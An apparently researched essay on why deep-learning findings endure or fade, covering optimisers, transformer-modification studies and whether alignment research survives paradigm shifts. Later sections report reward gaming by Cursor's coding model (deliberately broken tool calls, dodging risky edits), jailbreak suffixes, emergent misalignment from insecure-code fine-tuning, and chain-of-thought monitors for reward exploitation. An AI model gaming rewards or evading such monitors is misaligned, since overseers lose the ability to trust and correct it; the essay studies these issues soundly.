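Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which carry out instructions in sequence, while neural networks mostly need many multiplications at once. She points out that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Hardware explains the setback of the 1990s better than that of 1969, because no chip could have made a single-layer network solve the problem above. In the 1990s, researchers also lacked large labelled datasets and good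 starting weights.

Mixture-of-experts layers fit the lottery badly. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks, called experts, together with a gate that decided how much each should contribute:

```
output = p1×E1(x) + p2×E2(x) + ... + pn×En(x)
```

Here E1(x) is the first expert's output and p1 is its share. The separate experts were meant to keep different parts of a task from interfering with one another. Every expert ran on every input, so the method saved no computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed layers of experts between LSTM layers and ran only the few experts with the largest shares for each input, which let them build a network with up to 137 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each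 token.

Graphics processors are not especially good at running mixture-of-experts models. Tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and chips sit idle if the gate sends most tokens to the same few experts. Developers accepted these difficulties because they wanted models with more parameters than they could practically run on every token. The design had a different purpose in 1991, when nobody had much use for billions of extra parameters because networks were small and data was scarce.

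Optimisers are a better fit. Adam gives each weight its own step size but ignores how weights work together. Suppose the gradient for a table of four weights is

```
5.05  4.95
4.95  5.05
```

This is the sum of two patterns. In the strong one, all four weights move together. In the other, which is 100 times weaker, the two weights on the main diagonal move one way and the other two move the opposite way. Adam's first step moves all four weights by the same amount, so the weak pattern disappears. An optimiser that works on the whole table can give both patterns equal strength, which turns the gradient into

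```
1  0
0  1
```

Researchers had long known that methods of this kind could train networks in fewer steps, but they required too much computation for large networks. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, reduced the computation by keeping one matrix for the rows of each weight table and one for the columns. It still has to calculate roots of these matrices, which is slow. In 2024 a version of Shampoo won a public competition between training algorithms, reaching the target results about 28% faster than a well-tuned variant of Adam.

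Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced later that year, gets a similar result with a few matrix multiplications, the operation graphics processors do best. Moonshot AI used a version of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. It is less clear how much Muon helps. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned Adam more carefully in 2025 and found that the best optimisers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as Adam at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

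### When "obsolete" meant "too expensive"

Most of the field once ignored LSTMs, deep networks and matrix-based optimisers, though nobody had refuted them. They took too much computing time for the results they gave, and people later found ways to run them faster. A method that researchers call obsolete may therefore just be too slow, which new chips, a better algorithm or better code can change.

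Some ideas came back for reasons other than cost. ConvNeXt and R3GAN made old designs competitive again largely through better training and updated components, and strong regularisation became useful again when researchers ran short of new text. These examples don't show that most abandoned ideas will return, because comebacks are easy to name and nobody has counted the ideas that stayed abandoned because they were bad.

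The lottery is also hard to test, because nobody can see how a neglected idea would have done with the same investment. Hooker calls for better ways to measure what researchers give up by using existing hardware and software. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text. There is little sign so far that diffusion models would have done better, since they only matched well-tuned ordinary models at best in Xu and colleagues' tests.

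## What did the lasting findings have in common?

Famous failures and comebacks are a poor guide to how often findings last, because people remember them for being unusual. Testing many claims under the same conditions is more informative, and researchers have done this for changes to the transformer and for the optimisers that train it.

### Forty changes to the transformer

By 2020 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but few appeared in the most widely used models. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline was a nearly standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They pretrained every version on the same web text, almost always with the same hyperparameters, and then fine-tuned it on language understanding,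 summarising and question answering. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

Most of the changes did not help. Those that did fell into three groups:

- small changes, such as a different activation function or a simpler kind of normalisation
- changes that gave the model more parameters or made it slower, such as mixture-of-experts layers
- changes that their inventors had developed in the same codebase

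SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two sets of values together, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 and made training slightly faster.

The third group suggests that some gains depend on details of the code around them. Errors in reimplementing the techniques are a less likely explanation for the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The researchers also tried to improve one of the failed techniques, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After 25 attempts at tuning, its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Tuning might still have helped the other methods.

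SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers all did well in the controlled test and have since become common in large language models. Their popularity is not fully independent confirmation of the test's results, because Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the study, had helped to invent two of the three.

### The 2026 update

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer proposals and larger models. They tested 19 changes, though they count 20 methods because they include the unmodified baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tasks. Three baseline runs with different random seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

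Seven of the 19 changes scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored higher and six scored lower. But running 19 tests at the usual 5% level gives a 62% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.26%. Only two of the six gains, Softpick and HybridNorm, met this stricter threshold, while five of the six losses did.

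The researchers then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, with task scores in percentage points above or below the baseline. The baseline's loss at 1.2 billion parameters was 2.49.

| Modification | What it changes | Loss, 1.2 billion | Tasks, 1.2 billion | Tasks, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 2.48 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
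| HybridNorm | Moves some of the normalisation layers | – | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | 2.48 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| AttnRes | Gives each layer a learned mix of earlier layers' outputs | 2.82 | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores by the length of the text | 2.56 | −6.2 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Sets each attention weight independently of the others | 2.55 | −16.1 | −18.0 |

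HybridNorm failed at the larger size with all three random seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Softpick was therefore the only change that passed the correction and trained at both sizes. Even its gain is less certain than passing the correction suggests, because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.53%, which would not pass the corrected threshold.

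Seven changes that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also finished training at 3 billion, and all seven still beat it, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But their order changed a lot. The best at 3 billion had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with a single baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all seven looked better than they should have.

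Sigmoid attention and SSMax had losses only 2% to 3% above the baseline but scored 16 and 6 points lower on the tasks. A study that measured only loss would have badly underestimated the damage, though it would still have ranked both below the baseline. A 2% gap in loss is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly with extra computation. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that such a gap can correspond to about 40% more computation.

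The size of these drops also needs checking, because the results for individual tasks don't match the averages. For SSMax, Zhao and colleagues describe drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, which can't easily average 6. For sigmoid attention, they describe a drop of about 42 points on one task and 3 to 8 on each of the others, which would average at most 11.

The study has other limits. The researchers chose the changes by hand to cover several categories, so "most" refers to their selection, not to everything published since 2021. They ran most changes only once. They tuned none individually, so a change that works best with a different learning rate was at a disadvantage. They also simplified some designs. Their version of HyperConnections did badly, but it left out part of the original, whose inventors had reported gains in a much larger model.

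### Faster optimisers

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) instead tuned every method separately. They compared ten rivals with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. Other papers had claimed that AdamW needed 1.4 to 2 times as many tokens as such rivals to reach the same loss.

Many of those papers had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, enough to account for a claimed twofold speed-up. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals, including Muon, had only the modest speed-up mentioned earlier, which fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved results on other tasks. AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten tasks and Muon 67.0%. Comparisons made partway through training could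 also mislead, because the optimizers' ranking sometimes reversed as the learning rate came down.

Researchers disagree about whether the speed advantage over AdamW has to shrink as models grow. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to each network's width, using the μP rules from infinite-width theory. Muon and two related optimisers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared.

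Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, linked the shrinking speed-up to the usual constant weight decay. They replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which rescales each table of weights to its original overall size after every step. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW then needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss, compared with about 1.1 times without Hyperball. The shrinking speed-up therefore seems to be a *conditional* finding too.

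These comparisons measure training in tokens, but developers also care about time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon and AdamW on image and video-style generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two by training time on small models and found Muon ahead on images and AdamW ahead on language. The standard version of Muon took up over half of the training time, so faster code could change that result.

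Researchers can compare methods with fixed settings to learn whether a developer can add a change to an existing system and expect it to help, or tune each method separately to learn how good it can be. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should not need special settings. But fixed settings usually favour the older method, because people have spent years finding settings that suit it.

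### Six things to check

These studies and the earlier cases suggest six features that might predict whether a finding lasts:

- **Architectures:** Before the field changed its methods, researchers had shown the effect in at least two kinds of network, such as recurrent and convolutional ones.
- **Tuning:** The effect remains when people tune the competing methods equally well.
- **Scale:** Measurements at several sizes of model or dataset show that the effect stays steady or grows.
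- **Intervention:** Somebody has changed the supposed cause, kept everything else the same, and seen the effect change.
- **No shortage:** The effect does not depend on a shortage of data or computation that later eased.
- **Behaviour:** It is possible to state the finding without naming a component that later systems might lack.

The next table applies the tests to 15 findings. The scores are the author's judgement, made in hindsight. Many of these findings are well known because they failed, so the table cannot show what share of all findings last. A question mark means the test does not apply or the evidence is inconclusive. For architectures, only evidence from before the shift counts, since otherwise a finding would pass simply by surviving.

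| Finding | Outcome | Architectures | Tuning | Scale | Intervention | No shortage | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping long gradients stabilises training | Lasted | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalisation layers speed up training | Lasted | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining on more and broader data improves transfer | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
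| Agents exploit flaws in their reward | Lasted | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Equal tuning removes much of a new method's lead | Lasted | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution helps when images are scarce | Lasted | ? | ? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Newer recurrent cells beat the LSTM | Refuted | ? | No | ? | No | ? | No |
| LSTMs need a forget-gate bias of 1 | Moot | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
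| Image models need convolution | Refuted | ? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Removing the gender direction removes bias from word vectors | Refuted | No | ? | ? | No | Yes | No |
| Batch normalisation works by keeping layers' inputs stable | Re-explained | No | ? | ? | No | Yes | No |
| Large networks need dropout | Conditional | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Convolutional networks go by texture | Conditional | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
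| Wide networks behave like kernel methods | Conditional | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy means better transfer | Conditional | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes |

Leaving out the question marks, the counts are:

| | Architectures | Tuning | Scale | Intervention | No shortage | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, among findings that lasted | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
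| Passed, among the others | 2 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 9 |

Evidence from more than one architecture distinguishes the lasting findings from the others fairly well, but the sample is very small. If such evidence had nothing to do with whether a finding lasted, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

Passing an intervention test appears to separate lasting findings from failed ones even better, but this is partly circular, because four of the five findings that failed the test did so in the experiments that overturned them. For example, Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made layers' inputs unstable and found that batch normalisation still worked. Researchers had accepted these findings before anyone ran such an experiment.

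Dependence on a shortage hardly separates the lasting findings from the failed ones. It explains why dropout fell out of use in language models, but most findings that failed did so for other reasons. The table has too many question marks for equal tuning and scale to judge either, because researchers often hadn't checked them. The better evidence for them comes from the studies above and from older ones, such as Lucic and colleagues' comparison of GANs and Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers.

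### Findings that break the pattern

Normalisation lasted even though its original explanation was wrong. Weight decay is a similar case. Wen and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that normalisation layers largely cancel out the size of the weights, so penalising large weights can't be the main reason weight decay helps.

In such a network, weight decay mainly controls how fast the direction of the weights changes. Suppose a table of weights has overall length R, and each update has length η × U and is at right angles to it. If λ is the strength of the decay, then after one step

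```
new R² ≈ (1 − 2ηλ) × R² + η² × U²
```

The weights' length R stops changing when the two effects balance, at R² = ηU²/(2λ). The update's length relative to the weights, ηU/R, is then √(2ηλ). With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay λ of 0.1, that is about 0.014, so each step turns the weights by about 0.8 degrees. Quadrupling the decay doubles the turn. Real updates are more complicated, but the example shows why developers who believed the old explanation could still choose a useful setting. They chose it by checking the results, which didn't depend on the explanation.

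The kernel theory of wide networks is the opposite case. Jacot and colleagues' theorem is still correct, and the finding passes four of the five tests that apply to it. It concerns whole networks, covers more than one architecture, and matches a network more closely as the network gets wider. But it describes most practical networks poorly because they don't meet the proof's assumptions. They are too narrow for their depth and the amount of data they learn from. Infinite-width theory as a whole remained useful, since Qiu and colleagues' scaling rules come from a different infinite-width limit.

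The claim that convolution helps when images are scarce has lasted, within limits, even though it fails three of the four tests that apply to it. It lasted because it covers only cases where data is scarce. The broader claim that image models need convolution proved false once data was plentiful, but this did not contradict the narrower claim.

### Is every finding worth explaining?

A finding can be true and well explained without mattering much to anyone who builds a network. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers put too much effort into explaining such findings in isolation. They discuss three examples:

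- Double descent: as a network grows, its error on new data falls, rises and then falls again.
- Grokking: a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones.
- The lottery ticket hypothesis: a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well on its own.

All three effects are real, but they rarely appear in practical systems. Ordinary regularisation usually prevents double descent, and grokking occurs mostly with small, artificial datasets. The original way to find a "lottery ticket" was to train the large network first, which defeats the purpose of saving computation. Even so, 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three.

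Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a silly explanation to show how little use a narrow one can be. They rounded a network's weights and counted the prime numbers among them. The count closely followed test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking, but nobody would expect it to predict anything else. Jeffares and van der Schaar contrast such explanations with broad theories, which make predictions beyond the case that prompted them. On this view, double descent was worth studying because it made researchers reconsider the belief that once a model begins to overfit, making it larger can only make it worse.

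One objection is that curiosity is a good enough reason for research. Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want to discourage it, but they think most people in deep learning hope their work will eventually be useful. Another objection is that nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful. They reply that a rough guess is better than none, and that funding bodies already rely on such guesses. They admit that their claim about the prevalence of narrow explanations is subjective.

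What counts as practical also changes. Memorisation, for example, became a serious concern for language models once researchers began to repeat data. Being useful at the time does not guarantee that a finding will last. In 2015 the forget-gate bias helped people building real systems, but most of them had stopped using LSTMs within a few years.

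## What have alignment researchers inferred from this history?

Findings about AI safety could become moot, as the advice about the LSTM's forget gate did. Some alignment researchers expect this to happen to much of today's safety work. Others think the results of that work will carry over to later systems, or that researchers can at least choose work whose results will.

### Horses and cars

The pessimistic argument was circulating by 2018, and it compares AI safety to sanitation in the 1890s. New York then had more than 100,000 working horses, whose manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to clear it away. Then cars and electric trams replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared. Cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which the planner could not have prepared for.

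On this view, safety research can go to waste in two ways. The problem may disappear, as horse manure in the streets did when cars replaced horses, or it may remain while the old solutions stop working. Cars hurt pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but airbags and traffic lights are very different from the measures people took against the horses.

Traffic lights are a poor example, though, because London put one up outside Parliament in 1868 to control horse-drawn traffic. The idea carried over to cars because they also cross each other's paths. Whether a safety measure outlasts a technology therefore depends on which features of the technology it relies on.

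### Nine assumptions, eight years later

The 2018 argument came with a list of nine assumptions behind machine learning and a prediction that most would be obsolete within decades. Eight years is too short to test the prediction, but some of the assumptions have already weakened.

| Assumption in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training ends before deployment | Mostly holds |
| Reinforcement learning divides a task into separate steps | Holds, and matters more than in 2018 |
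| Training data comes from a source that does not change | Holds for pretraining, weaker for reinforcement learning |
| An agent chooses from a fixed set of actions | Holds for single tokens |
| The designer specifies what each action does | Has fallen for agents that use computers |
| Networks learn through small, gradient-based changes to their weights | Mostly holds |
| A model consists of a fixed set of parameters | Holds, though many systems also look things up |
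| Developers train systems on separate tasks with defined goals | Holds |
| Learning is a matter of estimating probabilities | Holds for pretraining |

Developers still freeze a model's weights before release. Telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfactory solution to continual learning, the problem of learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. But the reasoning models that companies use still do not learn continuously from their work, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), a profile of a start-up that sells a solution to this problem.

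The coding company Cursor has come close to dropping the first assumption. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' reactions to its coding model, retrains the model on them, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version still has fixed weights while people use it.

Flawed rewards caused trouble in this setup too. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. According to the 2018 argument, the problem of specifying rewards would matter only while most of the assumptions about reinforcement learning held. One of those assumptions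 had weakened here, but the problem had, if anything, got worse.

The assumption that data doesn't change has lasted partly because nobody has a good way to train models in a changing world that can't be reset. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how labs train models on millions of checkable tasks in simulated environments. This works best when many copies of a model can attempt the same task. Labs can easily copy a code repository, but they can't have a thousand agents practise on Amazon's real checkout page or rerun an election.

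The assumption about the effects of actions has changed the most. In 2017 DeepMind researchers tested agents on safety problems in small grid worlds, where an agent had a handful of moves with known effects. A current agent can run terminal commands, which can do almost anything a computer can. Its tokens still come from a fixed vocabulary, but according to ZenML, Cursor's team treats combinations of tool calls as the actions.

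Probability remains central to pretraining, where models learn to predict the next token. OpenAI has suggested tracking its base models' perplexity as a measure of progress, according to the newsletter *AI #197*.

### Learning without backpropagation

The strongest challenge to gradient-based learning comes from evolution strategies, an older method that most researchers thought hopeless for large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly made 30 altered copies of a model by adding a small random number ε to every weight, scored each copy on the task, and updated every weight by

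```
new w = w + α × average of (Z × ε)
```

α sets the step size, and Z is a copy's score relative to the group average. Suppose there are two copies, one with ε = 1 and Z = 1, the other with ε = −1 and Z = −1. The product of ε and Z is 1 for both, so the weight rises by α, toward the copy that did better.

The researchers tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. It raised the score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 0.7% to 37.3%, while GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, raised it to 14.8%. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi and colleagues used another implementation of GRPO and could not reproduce such a lead. The two methods scored within 3 to 4 points of each other.

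Abdi's team also found that evolution made models forget more of their earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that they attributed this to evolution's larger and less selective changes to the weights. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting result comes from one model, one small training set and one test, so it may only reflect overfitting.

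Even if evolution proves as good as GRPO, that would weaken the assumption only a little, because evolution still changes the weights in small steps and starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained.

### The pessimistic induction

The inference that today's assumptions will fall because earlier ones did resembles the pessimistic induction, an argument in the philosophy of science. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the theory that heat is a fluid and the theory that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. He argued that a theory's success is not good evidence that it is true, because successful theories have so often been wrong about what the world contains.

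John Worrall replied in 1989 that the equations often survive. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who believed in the ether, worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light that hits the surface head-on, his result is

```
share reflected = ((n1 − n2) / (n1 + n2))²
```

where n1 and n2 measure how much each material slows light. With 1 for air and 1.5 for glass, the share is 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetic fields gives the same formula, and physicists kept it when they gave up the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been right about the structure of light's behaviour and wrong about its nature. This position is called structural realism. Critics object that it is easy to pick out the structure afterwards, and that few theories leave their equations so intact.

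Neither argument fits deep learning very well. The theories on Laudan's list were false, but an LSTM is a tool that people replaced with a better one. Worrall's reply is too weak, because an equation can survive but stop being useful, as largely happened with the theorem about infinitely wide networks. Laudan also chose his own examples, so his list cannot show how often successful theories fail.

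### Principles that carry over

Some alignment researchers draw a practical lesson close to Worrall's. They advise looking first for principles simple and general enough to outlast the framework they came from, because such principles narrow the search for the next framework. They point to a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. For example, if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, momentum is conserved. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics and helped physicists find the new laws.

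For neural networks, an idea would at least have to work for both images and text, and in both convolutional networks and transformers. Evidence from several architectures was also one of the better predictors of whether a finding survived in the earlier comparison, though that comparison included few findings.

In January 2022, the same line of argument implied that the next paradigm was less than five years away. That was right if new training methods count, because developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2024, but wrong if a new paradigm has to replace the transformer. Tan and colleagues describe attention designs as diversifying rather than converging on a single successor. Anyone who avoided transformer research in 2022 because they expected transformers to disappear soon would have missed nearly five years of useful work.

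### What image-model research passed on

Chris Olah's team was a cautionary example in the same argument. The team had worked out in detail what parts of image networks do, but on this account it had to start almost from nothing when it turned to transformers. Others replied that the team's main ideas had carried over.

The published work supports the reply about ideas and the warning about details. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that networks represent features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that different networks learn similar features and circuits. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, a unit that detects cars gets its input from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

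That circuit does not help researchers understand a language model, and InceptionV1 has nothing like attention. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Olah and others at Anthropic had to develop new mathematics, and they began with models of at most two layers. They still looked for circuits, though, and they found induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", they make the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

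The unsolved problem of interpreting individual units also carried over from vision models to language models, where it was just as hard. Some units in InceptionV1 responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's team suspected that networks spread each feature over several units to fit in more features. In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity using only a few features at a time. It split the activity of 512 units in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that the original research had missed.

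The idea that different networks learn the same things is less secure. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1% to 5% of units had close counterparts in the other models. Features spread over several units may match better than single units.

### Do findings survive new abilities?

A more optimistic argument, also from 2022, is that experimental findings often hold even after models gain new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. It includes three examples from deep learning.

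The first is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in image classifiers in 2013. A simple classifier shows one reason they are so common. Suppose it multiplies each of 30,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.02. This reasoning does not depend on convolution or attention, and later architectures have also been vulnerable. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that made several chatbots answer requests they normally refuse.

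Another part of the argument was that training on such attacks is the main remedy everywhere. This part has held up less well, because some chatbot developers now also use separate classifiers to block harmful requests and answers.

The second example is that models pretrained on more data need fewer labelled examples for a new task. This still holds, and language models often need only a few examples in the prompt. But pretraining itself remains very inefficient. Patel puts models' efficiency during training at roughly a millionth of a person's, but gives no calculation.

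The third was openly a forecast that a capable network in an unfamiliar situation would choose among a small number of reasonable ways to extend what it had learned. If so, even weak evidence of what people want should be enough to steer it to the right one.

Experiments support the first half of this more than the second. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Running to the end was a reasonable extension of the training, but the wrong one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, so a narrow training signal can evidently lead to a bad extension too.

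The argument also draws on biology. From around 1940, a group of biologists studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could explain complex organisms. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used phages to show that DNA carries the virus's genetic information, as it does in people. François Jacob and Jacques Monod later found how the bacterium *E. coli* controls its genes for digesting lactose. These genes are grouped together, and a protein blocks them until lactose is present. Proteins also control human genes, though human genes are rarely grouped this way.

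One objection is that these biologists already knew a lot about people and could check what carried over. Aliens who had studied only *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two and navigates by following chemicals. Alignment researchers are more like the aliens, because the systems they most want to understand do not exist yet. Many findings may still carry over, but researchers may not know which ones until they can test them.

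### Repeating the experiments

Researchers could also repeat their experiments on the new systems. By 2026 some were arguing that this would work for much of the alignment research on language models, even if the new AI were quite different, such as a system that learns mainly by updating a store of memories or one that combines networks with symbolic rules. They assumed that people could still train such a system to do specific things, and that it would not be vastly more intelligent than people.

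Tests of behaviour would be the easiest to repeat, since they need no access to a system's inner workings. Researchers could also rebuild the deliberately flawed models they use for practice, such as language models trained to pursue a hidden objective that other teams were asked to find. Some tools for looking inside models might work too. Any general system needs only a small part of its knowledge at a time, so a few components should be enough to describe its activity.

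Research on models' written reasoning is an exception, because another kind of system might not write any. A test may also run unchanged on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. For example, a questionnaire that identifies flattery in language models might not predict how a different system behaves. Bias scores for word vectors had a similar problem. Researchers would have to check each test against behaviour again. A flaw they train into a new system might also differ from one that arises by itself, and the system might be better at recognising tests.

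### How soon could the next change come?

Repeating the research would take time, and a new paradigm might not leave much. People who doubt that language models can lead to human-level AI often conclude that such AI is far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, Scott Alexander argues that this does not follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. His figures fit the formula

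```
chance of a successor within s years = s / (t + s)
```

where t is the technology's age. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The formula uses no information about AI except a date. In January 2022, when the transformer was four and a half years old, the formula would have given roughly even odds of a successor by now. None has come, which is weak evidence either way. The result also depends heavily on the date chosen. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with long chains of reasoning in 2024, and applied to that date, the formula would give even odds of the next advance of that size arriving within two years.

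Alexander also expects a new method to catch up quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time building larger models and already have the computing power to do that again. If language models stop improving, he expects labs to try existing proposals. The return of recurrent networks shows that old designs can be revived, but scaling them up can go wrong, as MiniMax found with its hybrid model.

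### Studying deep learning in general

Other alignment researchers prefer to study what deep networks have in common. They want to know how networks form concepts, what fine-tuning changes inside them, and whether anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it. This work, often called the science of deep learning, is a bet that dangerous systems will be neural networks trained with some form of gradient descent, so it could remain useful even if transformers are replaced. It requires more assumptions than theories of rational agents but fewer than research on attention heads. Work with fewer assumptions is more likely to stay relevant, but it usually reveals less about any particular system.

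The main argument for this research is that behavioural tests may not be enough, because a model might behave well in every test but differently once people rely on it. A physicist can predict a bomb's effects without exploding it, but nobody can tell from a network's design and training data whether it will deceive people.

Critics reply that many academics already study these questions, that progress has been slow, and that a better understanding of training mainly helps people build more powerful models. The results so far partly support them. Hyperparameter transfer and the fitted curves for reinforcement learning make training cheaper or easier to plan, but neither helps predict deception. Still, the expectation that gradient descent would remain in use seems right so far, since the major systems all depend on it.

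## Which alignment findings depend on how today's models are built?

Deep learning has always used gradient descent, but many alignment findings also depend on newer features of AI models, such as pretraining on human writing or reasoning in ordinary words. Some of these features are already changing. A finding that depends on several of them could become moot, as the advice about the LSTM's forget gate did. Other findings depend on so few features that they would apply to almost any trained system.

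### Reading a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before it answers. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read what a stronger OpenAI model wrote during coding tasks and look for attempts to exploit flaws in the reward. They found that this can work far better than checking only the model's actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

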